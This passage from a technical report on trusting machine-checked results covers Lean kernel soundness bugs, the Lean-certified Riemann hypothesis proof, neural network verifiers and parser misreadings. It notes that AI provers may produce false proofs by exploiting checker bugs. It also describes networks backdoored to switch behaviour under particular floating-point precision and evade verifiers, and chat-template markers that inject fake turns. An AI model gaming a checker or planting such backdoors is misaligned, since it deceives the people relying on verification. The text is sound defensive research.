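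The two defects were easier to combine than the phrase "two unrelated defects" suggests. An attacker facing two checkers needs a single proof that fools both, and normally one checker would reject the part that fools the other. In this case the official kernel ignored one part of the proof, so an attacker could put anything there, including something designed to fool another checker. Lean's developers made the same point in the release notes and advised anyone worried about malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

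People disagree about how much of this was coincidence. According to de Moura's postmortem, Kumar believes the timing was accidental but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested that both defects surfaced in the same month because strong enough models had just become available. The other discoveries of that summer support Breitner on the general timing, but they don't explain why the proof relied on the nanoda defect Chen had just reported. If the model had read the report, that would explain it. The question is unsettled, but either way, an out-of-date second checker gives much weaker protection than a current one, since attackers can read its bug reports.

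The third checker, lean4lean, would not have helped, because it had the same defect as the official kernel. Its developers had carried over the official code for data types. The section "How to shrink what must be believed" discusses how independent two implementations really are.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the case, notes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. But systems in the HOL family usually construct new data types outside the kernel, from simpler definitions the kernel already accepts. A mistake in that code makes the construction fail, so the system wrongly rejects the data type. Lean's kernel generates the rules for new data types itself, so a mistake there can let a falsehood through. Lean's approach makes data types convenient and fast to use, but it puts intricate code into the trusted computing base.

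### Defects around the Collatz case

The phantom parameters were one of several soundness problems that Lean's developers fixed within a month. Lean's release notes of 10 August list twelve kernel changes, five of which closed known soundness holes. Two of those holes could have misled someone who ran comparator with the official kernel alone. The table covers the main defects, except the Collatz one, from those notes, an earlier release and a later one.

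| Fixed in release of | What went wrong | What would have stopped a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Kernel accepted some definitions containing a variable that nothing had introduced | Comparator |
| 10 August | Kernel failed to recognise that some types might turn out to be propositions | An external checker such as nanoda |
| 21 August | Kernel treated "cannot tell whether this is a proposition" as "no" | Probably lean4lean; nanoda accepted the false proof |
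| 21 August | Kernel's memory of past comparisons changed later answers | Nanoda, or Breitner's new checker |
| 21 August | A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt memory | Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime |
| 21 August | Older versions of GMP, a library for large numbers, gave wrong results in rare cases | Kernels that do not use GMP |

The question of what counts as a proposition comes up twice because Lean keeps propositions and data separate. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must not allow data to be extracted from a proof. Otherwise, two proofs containing different numbers would make those numbers equal. The kernel therefore checks whether something is a proposition before it allows a field to be extracted from a proof. When it could not determine the answer, it continued as if the answer were no, when it should have rejected the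 input. Nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof, and unlike in the Collatz case, a single exploit worked on both checkers.

The developers corrected the function, then found an old copy of it in another file, next to a comment saying that the code there should use the shared function. They applied the same fix to the copy. Lean's notes for 21 August list both changes.

A subtler defect came from the way the kernel reused past comparisons. The kernel's equality test never accepts two different things as equal, but it sometimes fails to match two that are equal. To save time, the kernel stored successful comparisons and chained them together, so if A had matched B and B had matched C, it reported that A matched C without testing them. These chained answers were correct, but they meant that the same comparison could fail early in a check and succeed later. An attacker could use this inconsistency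 to create a data type whose rules contradicted each other. The new version stores only the exact pairs it has compared. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the defect with the company's internal models and reported it, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two different exploits for it.

The last two rows of the table are about software underneath the kernel. The counter in the runtime tracks how many places are using an object, so that Lean can free the memory when none are. An attacker with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory could push the counter past its 32-bit limit, and the kernel would keep using memory that Lean had already freed. Lean's developers note that attackers could extend this into a proof of False. Reading the kernel's code line by line would not have revealed the problem. The arithmetic problem came from the version of GMP in Lean's portable Linux releases, which was years out of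 date.

The Lean developers also added a check to guard against errors in the kernel itself. When the kernel generates the rules for a new data type, it now checks them as it would check definitions from an untrusted source. This changes nothing for correct definitions, and some future mistakes will cause the kernel to reject a definition.

AI models helped to find several of these defects. Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find the one fixed on 22 July. An earlier search, in March 2026, used Claude to look for soundness bugs in proof assistants and produced seven proofs of a falsehood in Rocq. The Rocq search had better hints than the search of Lean's checkers, so this doesn't show that Rocq is less sound than Lean. Constructing a proof like Kumar's once took years of experience with a proof assistant's internals, but an AI system that writes proofs may now produce one by accident while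 trying to satisfy the checker.

### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis rests on

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero, has deep consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone can read. The next day the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematical library, certified the proof as correct. *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reprints their joint statement, which gives four grounds: the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, the code compiles, it proves exactly that theorem, and several checkers accept the proof.

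People had to confirm that the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis means what Riemann meant. Mathlib already contained this statement, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced it. It was written with no proof to accommodate, so nobody could have bent it to suit Alpöge's proof, and specialists in Lean and in number theory had examined it. For the comparison, the communities wrote a small file that states the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two tools, comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem has the same statement.

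According to Head Topics' Japanese report *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who published a log of the checks, also tested the theorem's meaning by checking whether it yields other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. A subtly wrong definition would probably fail this test.

**The exporter.** The independent checkers read an export rather than Alpöge's source files. The export is a plain data file containing the proof and everything it depends on, so hostile code in the source never reaches the checkers. If the exporter garbled a step of the proof, the checkers would almost certainly reject it, and if they accepted it, it would still be a valid proof of whatever theorem the file contained. An exporter error in the statement is a greater risk. Comparator exports both the challenge and the solution with the same program,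 so an error that distorted a definition in the same way in both files would leave them matching. Dozens of people produced the identical export file, which rules out an accident on one machine but not an error in the exporter they all used. To guard against such an error, someone can read the statement in the exported file, which some external checkers can print in raw form, according to the Lean manual.

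The Nanoda kernel accepted the full export in about 28 minutes and the con-leche kernel in just over three, according to Head Topics. Lean4lean passed all 175,187 files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computation steps. The joint statement also names the official kernel, but Sutherland's own run of that kernel on the complete export was still in progress on 22 November, according to the Russian news report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). Both can be true if the communities relied on somebody else's run. The official kernel had also replayed the files one by one, according to *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) on the Hong Kong site unwire.hk, and the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

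Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that using several checkers helps because a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be in another. That is usually true, but the August defect fooled both the official kernel and nanoda. The checkers con-leche and con-ron provide stronger evidence because each has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. More than thirty checkers are now tested in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test suite, but most have no such proof. Even a proved checker runs as an ordinary program, and *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for kernel writers, notes that users also trust the compiler or interpreter of the language a checker is written in.

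**The logic.** The proofs about con-leche and con-ron assume set theory, as does any argument that Lean's logic is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, by Bresolin and Mamino, shows that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if ordinary set theory is consistent with infinitely many *inaccessible cardinals* added. These are infinite sizes so large that the ordinary axioms cannot prove they exist. The two systems also prove exactly the same statements in second-order arithmetic, which covers whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The Riemann hypothesis has equivalent forms about whole numbers alone, so the Lean proof means that this stronger set theory proves it too. Few mathematicians doubt that theory, but its consistency is an assumption.

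A hardware fault, such as a bad memory chip, could in principle make a checker accept a proof it should reject. In this case, that would have to happen on different machines running different checkers, and the people who compiled the library would still have had to arrive at the same export file. Random faults are therefore a negligible worry for this proof, but a more realistic one for a laboratory that runs one checker once, on one computer, and signs the result.

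## Neural network verifiers: from exact arithmetic to the deployed model

Unlike the zeta function, a deployed neural network is a program that computes with rounded numbers, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic can be correct and still mislead people about the network. *Neural network verifiers* are tools that produce proofs about neural networks. In the braking example, a verifier takes the place of the solver. Most verifiers give a verdict without a certificate, so the verifier often takes the checker's place too, and the whole tool then belongs to the trusted computing base.

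### What a verifier claims

A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output. It returns "safe" if it shows that the condition holds for every input in the region, "unsafe" if it finds an input in the region that breaks the condition, and "unknown" otherwise. For the braking network, property P specifies both the region and the condition.

Most research concerns image classifiers. For these, the region usually contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and the condition is that all of them get the same label. A classifier scores each label and picks the one with the highest score, so the verifier has to show that the right label's score minus any other label's score, the *margin*, stays above zero throughout the region.

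A verifier that answers "unsafe" can produce the offending input, called a *counterexample*, and anyone can run the network on it.

### Bounds and case splitting

A region contains far too many inputs to test one by one, so verifiers calculate with ranges, a method called *bound propagation*. From the range of each input variable, a verifier computes a range that must contain the value of each neuron in the first layer. It uses those ranges to bound the second layer, and continues to the output. The proof is complete if even the worst value in the output's range meets the condition.

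Suppose a tiny network has one input x between −1 and 1. Neuron a equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Neuron b equals −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. Both are ReLUs, a common kind of neuron that replaces negative values with zero. The condition to verify is that the output, 3 − 2a − 2b, stays positive.

Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so the output is at least 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. That bound is too loose to prove the network safe, because it assumes a and b can both be 1, which is impossible. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, then b is 0, and if x is at most 0, then a is 0. In both cases the output is at least 1, which meets the condition, so the network is safe.

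Each split can double the number of cases, so in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Practical tools compute tighter bounds that track how neurons depend on one another, and split only where those bounds are inconclusive. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the best tools in this annual contest do both on GPUs. Such tools are large, heavily optimised programs, and many call outside optimisation software.

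### A margin smaller than the rounding error

Computers usually store a network's numbers in a fixed number of bits. The common 32-bit format uses 23 of them for the binary digits after the leading 1, so the next number it can represent after 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, or about 1.00000012. The computer has to round anything in between.

Suppose a verifier proves that the right label always wins by at least one billionth, and that for one image the exact scores are 1.000000001 and 1. The proof is correct for exact arithmetic, but 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds both scores to 1, so the label depends on how the software breaks ties. Computing the scores also takes thousands of multiplications and additions. Near 1, a single operation can be off by about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is 60 times the proved margin, so a few such errors can put the wrong label ahead.

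If engineers can show that rounding never changes any score by more than e, a result proved with a margin above 2e also holds for the deployed network. A margin of 0.01 would normally be ample for an ordinary network.

But e is not always small. Just above 2²⁴, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 2 apart, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, and 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0. If the computer subtracts first, it gets the correct answer, 1. The order of additions therefore matters, and the programmer often doesn't control it, because GPUs add many numbers in parallel.

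### Networks that pass verification and then misbehave

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that the gap between exact arithmetic and the deployed model has practical consequences. They found inputs to a trained network for which a verifier's "safe" verdict was false. They also constructed networks that led a second kind of verifier to wrong results. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues attacked the verifier's own arithmetic with a network that triggered numerical errors in the optimisation software some verifiers use.

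Verifiers based on bound propagation round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the exact answer always lies inside the computed range. However, *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proved that this range need not contain the answer that the deployed network gives.

One experiment used five copies of a handwritten-digit classifier, each with a backdoor that responds to the numerical precision or to the order of additions and then changes the network's predictions. The copies label 98.11% of test images correctly when the backdoor is inactive and 0.11% when it is active. One copy, run on a GPU in PyTorch, scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them ten at a time.

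Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 test images. All ten configurations missed the precision backdoor and the hardest of the three order backdoors. All ten found the easiest order backdoor, and four found the middle one, which the researchers attributed to luck. The precision backdoors did activate, but the hardest order backdoor did not activate in any of the eight environments they tried, so the failure to detect it shows only a potential risk.

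An honestly trained network is very unlikely to contain a backdoor that opens only at 32-bit precision, so a laboratory that verifies its own model should worry more about thin margins. Someone who verifies a stranger's model has to consider the backdoor. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not reveal it, because the network behaves properly when computed exactly.

Szász and colleagues describe when a verifier could solve the problem, though they did not build one. If the deployed software always uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding, and bound propagation follows them exactly, the bounds will contain the true output. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover every possible order, and they suspect finding the worst one is computationally intractable.

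Later work addresses the gap between exact arithmetic and the deployed model. *TorchLean* (2026) describes a framework in Lean that gives a network's definition, execution and verification one shared meaning, although the fast numerical routines remain trusted. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the robustness of the network as the hardware computes it. *TAO* (2025) addresses the related problem of checking that somebody ran a given network correctly when different machines give slightly different results. Its protocol accepts results within a tolerance set for each type of operation.

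### Planted counterexamples

Ordinary programming errors can also cause a false "safe", and they are hard to find because nobody knows the right answer for difficult problems. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported every problem in one set of image-recognition networks as safe, and no other entrant could find a counterexample. The verdicts later turned out to be unsound because of trouble with an outside solver.

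Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, responded by building problems whose answer they knew. In the terms used here, they made must-reject fixtures, as follows:

1. They chose a random input and label, with a region around the input.
2. They picked a point close to the region's edge and assigned it a wrong label.
3. They trained a network to give that point the wrong label by a narrow margin, and to resist attacks in the rest of the region.
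4. They attacked the finished network with much stronger methods, and kept the problem only if those attacks did not find the planted point.

The last step is there because verifiers usually try a quick search for counterexamples first. If that search succeeds, the code that computes bounds and splits cases never runs, so it is not tested. The test set also includes 260 problems without a planted point, so that developers could not assume "unsafe" was always right.

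The benchmark has 26 small networks and 206 problems with hidden counterexamples, so a "safe" verdict on any of those problems is an error. The counts below follow from the percentages that Zhou and colleagues report for each network.

| Verifier | False "safe" verdicts | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Transformers and networks with tanh neurons |
| α,β-CROWN | 10, or 7 with another way of splitting | Networks with average pooling |
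| NeuralSAT | 10, or 4 with another way of splitting | Networks with average pooling |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | Does not support the transformers |
| PyRAT | 0 | Does not support the transformers |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both used a library called auto_LiRPA. Average pooling replaces each small window of values with its average, and the library assumed that the window always moves by exactly its own width. Where that was false, the library gave wrong bounds without any warning. Its developers fixed the error after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Anyone who had taken the agreement of the two verifiers as confirmation would have been misled. Marabou's developers suspect its interaction with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, but the exact cause is unknown.

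Zhou and colleagues also measured how large an error has to be before the benchmark reveals it. They introduced errors into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and tested them on four of the networks. When the altered verifiers shrank their ranges, the first false "safe" appeared only at a reduction of 26% to 50%, depending on the network and tool. When they skipped cases at random, it appeared only once they skipped 38% to 45% of them, so a verifier that ignored a third of its cases would have passed on these networks.

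### Wrong answers in the competition

The verifier competition VNN-COMP gives a tool 10 points for a correct verdict and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The organisers usually don't know the correct verdict, so when tools disagree, a tool that answered "unsafe" must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it.

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found that the same counterexample could break the condition on one machine and not on another, so they scored the contest twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The table shows wrong answers in the main track. Vibecheck, Bright and n2v, which entered only in 2026, had none.

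| Tool | 2025, exact | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| ACT | not entered | not entered | 10 |
| SuperSimple | not entered | not entered | 14 |
| Agate | not entered | not entered | 955 |

These figures overstate the number of false "safe" verdicts, because they also include "unsafe" verdicts with a missing or invalid counterexample. Agate's developer says a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples contributed to Agate's total. SobolBox samples inputs instead of proving anything, and its developer describes its "safe" verdicts as unsound.

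The tolerance reversed some results. On the 2025 version of SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN reported a counterexample for all 50 problems, while NeuralSAT reported 12 as safe and CORA reported 18. Exact scoring gave points for both the counterexamples and the "safe" verdicts. With the tolerance, all 30 "safe" verdicts counted as wrong. Under exact scoring, NNV came first on a set of image classifiers with 190 "safe" verdicts. With the tolerance, 19 of them counted as wrong, and the penalties cut its score from 1,900 points to −1,140.

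For 2026, the organisers decided that a counterexample can overturn a "safe" verdict only if it violates the condition, with no tolerance, when the network runs in one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this reference run also uses rounded arithmetic, so borderline verdicts still depend on the chosen environment.

A more serious weakness of the contest is that it doesn't penalize a false "safe" verdict unless someone finds a counterexample. In 2026 ACT declared all 200 problems in a set of vision transformers safe, while the next best tool proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, so all 200 verdicts scored as correct. Marabou's perfect but mistaken result in 2023 appears to have been on the same set. ACT may be right, but the competition results can't confirm it.

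The same caution applies to the record of Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It solved 3,108 problems in the main track without a recorded error. That is good evidence for the 1,161 "unsafe" verdicts, because the organisers ran the counterexamples, but weaker evidence for the 1,947 "safe" ones. The organisers' long-term goal is to require proofs for "safe" verdicts too.

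### Certificates for "safe" verdicts

Marabou can already produce such proofs. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes this feature and a simple, separate program that checks the proofs. Each proof is a tree that records the verifier's case splits. Each branch ends with a short list of numbers that the checker uses to confirm that no unsafe input exists in that case.

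For example, the tiny network from earlier outputs 3 − 2x when x is at least 0. An unsafe input in this case would need 3 − 2x ≤ 0, and the region requires x ≤ 1. Adding the first inequality to twice the second gives 3 ≤ 2, which is false, so this case contains no unsafe input. The certificate for the case is the pair of multipliers 1 and 2. In the other case, the output is 3 + 2x, the region requires −x ≤ 1, and the same multipliers give the same contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

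The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, then multiplies and adds at the end of each branch. It also checks the proofs of any tighter bounds that the verifier derived. It never has to search, so the large program that found the multipliers can stay outside the trusted base.

The proof checker must also be correct. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that uses rounded arithmetic, so it is open to some of the errors it is meant to catch. Researchers have therefore written another checker in Imandra, a programming language with its own theorem prover. An early account, *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), describes its exact arithmetic and its several checking modes, which are offered because more reliable checking is usually slower. *A Certified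 Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes how the checker uses proved theorems to certify the contradiction at the end of each branch. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes certificates made of exact fractions that don't depend on any particular solver.

Proof size is the main practical obstacle. The time to check one set of multipliers grows only in proportion to the size of the data, according to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025). But the number of case splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues made proofs 37% to 82% smaller by removing unneeded facts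 that the verifier had learned. Checking took 30% to 88% less time, but verification took 7% to 20% longer. Marabou's proof mode also supports only some of the verifier's features, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024).

A certificate also leaves three things to trust besides the checker, including the step from the model file to the inequalities, which the section "Parsers" covers. If the program that writes the inequalities used auto_LiRPA's old assumption about average pooling, the certificate would be valid for a different network from the deployed one.

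We must also trust that the property is the right one to check. A common robustness property requires every image near a photograph to get the same label as the photograph. A network satisfies this property even if it gives them all the same wrong label.

The third is the arithmetic of the deployed network. An exact checker avoids rounding, but the deployed network still rounds, so the backdoor that opens only at 32-bit precision could pass with a valid certificate. The laboratory with the braking network could commit to specific software, hardware and order of operations, bound the rounding error they can cause, and prove that the braking force exceeds the required minimum by more than that bound. Its signed statement would then have to name that environment. If the laboratory can't do this, it should sign only the weaker claim that P holds for the network in exact arithmetic.

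## Parsers: whether the checker read what the author wrote

The claim that P holds in exact arithmetic still assumes that the checker examined the network in the laboratory's file. A checker works only on the structure that a parser builds from the file, such as a formula or a network. Most soundness proofs start from that structure, so they do not cover parsing errors.

Philipp's project includes a checker whose proof goes further. It handles yes-or-no formulas like the four-condition example, and its theorem has this form:

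*If the checker accepts the file b, then parse(b) is a formula f, and no choice of values satisfies f.*

The words "parse(b) is a formula f" tie the result to the bytes. Without them, the theorem would be about some formula f, and nothing would show that f was the one in the file. Even with them, the theorem assumes that "parse" reads the format correctly, which people can only judge by reviewing the definition of "parse".

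Most misreadings do little harm, because a certificate written for one formula rarely fits another. The checker rejects the certificate and somebody investigates. A misreading is dangerous if the solver and the checker share it, if somebody wrote the certificate to exploit it, or if the misread formula happens to be unsatisfiable.

### Misread formulas

Programs that work on yes-or-no formulas exchange them in a format called DIMACS. In a DIMACS file, 8 means "variable 8 is true", -8 means "variable 8 is false", and 0 marks the end of a condition (a *clause*). Philipp gives a file with two clauses:

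1. `8 0`
2. `-010 0`

The first clause requires variable 8 to be true, and the second, written with -010, requires variable 10 to be false. Both can hold at once, so the formula has a solution. But drat-trim, a widely used proof checker, treats a number with a leading zero as octal (base 8), where "10" means eight. It therefore read the second clause as "variable 8 is false", which contradicts the first, and accepted a one-line "proof" that the formula has no solution. Philipp's own checkers read -010 as -10 and reject the proof. Solvers don't normally write leading zeros, but a script that pads numbers to line up columns could.

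The next case involves SMT-LIB, a language for problems that also contain numbers and other kinds of data. An SMT-LIB script can open a temporary scope, add conditions inside it, and close it again, which cancels those conditions. Philipp's example has five steps:

1. open a scope;
2. require x = 1;
3. close the scope;
4. require x = 2;
5. ask whether a solution exists.

The correct answer is yes, with x = 2. Sundance, a new solver that produces proofs, ignored the commands that open and close scopes. It combined both conditions into one problem, answered that no solution exists, and supplied a proof. Philipp's verified checker correctly accepted the proof, because x cannot be both 1 and 2, but the problem it proved unsolvable was not the one in the script. Philipp's SMT checkers avoid this by reading the script themselves and accepting a proof only if every condition it uses is in force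 at the query. Sundance's maintainers plan to fix the defect.

A parser can also resolve a name to the wrong definition. An SMT-LIB script can define several temporary names at once, and none of those definitions can refer to the others. If a script has already declared a, then "let a be 5 and b be a" gives b the value of the earlier a. Boolector instead gave b the value 5, so it reported that b could not be 0, although the earlier a was free to be 0. An older version of Bitwuzla also gave b the value 5 in some cases.

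In another of Philipp's cases, the fault lay between two trusted parsers in the project itself. Verus, which verifies Rust programs, turns each program into queries for a solver. One part of Philipp's pipeline, the validator, confirms that a query has the intended meaning, and another part certifies the solver's answer. The validator writes out the exact text it approved, and the certification step works on that text, so both steps handle the same query.

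The validator and the checker had separate parsers. A reviewing agent constructed a symbol that the two parsers split differently into *tokens*, the words and signs of a formal language. The validator approved one query, the checker certified another, and the pipeline reported a spurious query as both validated and certified. The agents' own tests had passed, and the validator had reported full success in every previous round of review. Testing each parser separately would probably have missed the defect, which appeared only when the two read the same text differently.

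### Statements that display as something else

A proof assistant also has to turn its internal structures back into readable text. Pollack's *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* separates two questions about a formal proof. The first is whether the proof follows the rules of the formal system, which a machine can check. The second is whether the proved statement means what somebody claims it means. This question is informal, and people have to answer it, which in practice they do by reading the text on the screen.

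The formula a proof assistant displays can differ from the one it proved. Wiedijk (2012) named this problem after Pollack in *Pollack-inconsistency*. A proof assistant is *Pollack-consistent* if it can correctly read back every formula it prints, and *Pollack-inconsistent* if some formula comes back as a different one. In a Pollack-inconsistent system, a sound kernel can prove a true statement while the screen shows a false one.

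The proof assistant HOL Light provides a vivid case, which Adams (2016), in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, describes. HOL Light writes "?x." for "there is an x such that" and "!y." for "for every y". It also allows a variable to have almost any name, including one with spaces and punctuation. Adams named a variable "!y. y" and proved that some number x equals it, which is trivially true. HOL Light displayed the theorem as:

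`?x. !y. y = x`

A person would take this to mean that some number equals every number, which is false. Adams also notes that HOL Light never displays types, so a theorem proved only for a type with a single element can seem to hold for everything. Isabelle, Coq (now Rocq) and Mizar have had display problems too.

Wiedijk (2011), in *Stateless HOL*, found another case while building a version of HOL Light that lets users withdraw definitions. A user could define X as 0, withdraw the definition, and define X as 1. The kernel treated the two Xs as different objects, so nobody could prove 0 = 1 from them. But the screen showed both "X = 0" and "X = 1" as theorems.

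Wiedijk remarked that the original HOL Light was already Pollack-inconsistent and that apparently nobody thought this was serious. That is understandable if the people who write proofs are careful and honest. Adams thought an auditor should assume the opposite, and added that automatic proof routines might generate odd variable names by accident. Adams's assumption is safer for proofs that AI agents write and nobody reads.

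*Just Type It in Isabelle!* (Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Isabelle2025-2 still sometimes omitted a necessary type when printing a statement. If two parts of a pair had to have the same type, Isabelle could print the pair without that constraint, and reading the text back in would give a more general pair whose parts could have different types. The cause was a faulty optimisation in the code that decides which types to print. Kappelmann and colleagues repaired it, then had AI agents write machine-checked proofs that the method preserves meaning when text is printed and read back. The proofs cover a simplified version without the optimisations, so they don't cover the kind of code that had failed.

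Kudryashov, Liu and Pu (2025) agreed in a forum discussion that Lean sometimes fails to read back text it has printed. One reason is that Lean normally works out which definition of an operation applies to a given type, so if a statement uses an unusual definition, the printed text may not show it. Comparator, Lean's tool for checking submitted proofs, avoids the problem by comparing statements in their internal form.

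### What random testing found in a verified compiler

Compilers offer older evidence that errors concentrate in the parts a proof doesn't cover. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) reports that Csmith, a program that tests compilers by generating random C programs, found more than 325 previously unknown bugs over three years. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

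CompCert, one of the compilers Csmith tested, comes with a machine-checked proof that compiling preserves a program's meaning. At the time, the proof covered the *middle end*, the stages that transform and optimise a program after the compiler has read it, but not everything before and after those stages. Verified systems of the period usually left parsers, among other parts, unproved. Csmith found errors in CompCert's unproved parts that made it produce wrong code without warning.

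The testers found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, though they had found middle-end bugs in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, a development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time, according to a passage quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019). This result is good evidence that the proof worked, but it is also a reason to ask which parts of a compiler the word "verified" covers before relying on it.

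### Model files, chat templates and extracted answers

AI pipelines contain many parsers that their builders may not think of as parsers. The laboratory with the braking network has at least one, the model loader. What can go wrong in it depends on the file format.

*Pickle* is Python's general format for saving objects, and many PyTorch models have used it. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the loader carries out, which can include calls to other functions. Loading a stranger's model can therefore run the stranger's code on the machine that is about to check it. If that happens, no later verdict from that machine is reliable.

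*Safetensors* is a format designed to avoid this. It holds only a header, which lists the name, shape and position of each block of weights, and the weights themselves, so there is no code to execute. But the header is written in JSON, a common text format, and many JSON parsers silently keep the last entry when a name appears twice. The safetensors format forbids duplicate names, so a correct loader rejects such a file. A loader that doesn't check for duplicates could read different weights from the same file than another loader does, and the hash H would match for both. The file also doesn't record how the blocks of weights connect. Separate code or a configuration file does that, so a hash of the weights alone does not identify the network.

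Verifiers usually read networks from *ONNX* files, which describe the connections as well as the weights. Each file includes the version of ONNX's operations it uses, because their definitions change. For example, version 13 changed the default behavior of softmax, which turns scores into positive shares that add up to 1. For a three-dimensional input, the shares in each two-dimensional slice used to add up to 1, and now the shares in each row do. A loader that ignored the version number would build a different network and report no error. Simple tests with two-dimensional inputs would still pass, because the old and new defaults give the same result on them.

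The average-pooling error in auto_LiRPA, the library that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT share, had the same effect. If that library had written the inequalities for a certificate, the checker would have confirmed a correct argument about the wrong problem, as Philipp's checker did with Sundance's proof. To prevent this, the checker has to derive the inequalities from the model file itself.

Tests of language models depend on a *chat template*, a program that turns a list of messages into the single text the model receives, with markers to show who wrote each part. Some templates add default instructions when the tester supplies none. If a laboratory tests a model with one template and releases it with another, it has tested the model on text that its users' conversations will never produce. The template must also match the *tokenizer*, the program that splits the text into the units a model processes.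 If a user's message contains the same characters as a marker, some tokenizers will treat them as a real marker, and the model will receive a conversation with a turn that never happened. As with Philipp's crafted symbol, each program may work as designed while the combination fails.

After the model responds, code has to find the final answer in the text. Suppose the right answer is 24 and the model writes 1,024. Code that takes the last unbroken run of digits will extract 024, convert it to 24, and mark the wrong answer correct.

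Code that reads a program's verdict can make the same mistake. While testing the project's defences, Philipp twice recorded an exit code of 0, meaning success, for a certificate that the checker had rejected with an exit code of 1. The measuring script had passed the checker's output to another program before reading the exit code, so it read the wrong one.

### Remedies, strongest first

A parser can be verified against a written *grammar*, an exact definition of which texts are valid and what structure each one has. Without a grammar, nobody can say whether drat-trim or Philipp's checker reads -010 correctly. Philipp compared two checkers on 14,555 cases and found six differences between their parsers, which led the project to adopt a single byte-by-byte grammar for DIMACS. A proof can then show that the parser follows the grammar on every possible input, including malicious ones. People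 still have to review the grammar, but they no longer need to trust the parser's code.

A small grammar makes this easier. Philipp's SMT parsers accept only the part of SMT-LIB that Verus uses, and the parser for bit-level queries rejects any temporary name that hides an existing one, which rules out the Boolector confusion. Published standards contain mistakes, so copying one is not enough. Philipp found an SMT-LIB definition that a parser cannot read because of a misplaced parenthesis, and a description of a number conversion that, taken literally, gives different results from the solver z3 on 12,867 inputs. The project implemented the evidently intended meaning and recorded the deviations.

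**Comparing parse trees.** Philipp's project has verified parsers for two of its formats but not for SMT-LIB, where the unverified Rust parser alone has 1,659 lines. For SMT-LIB, the project compares the *parse trees* (the structures a parser builds from its input) that two parsers write out in a common form. The trees matched on about 6,200 files. After the crafted-symbol case, the project added a permanent test that also compares tokens. The two parsers in that test agreed on all the project's files and on two million generated or altered inputs.

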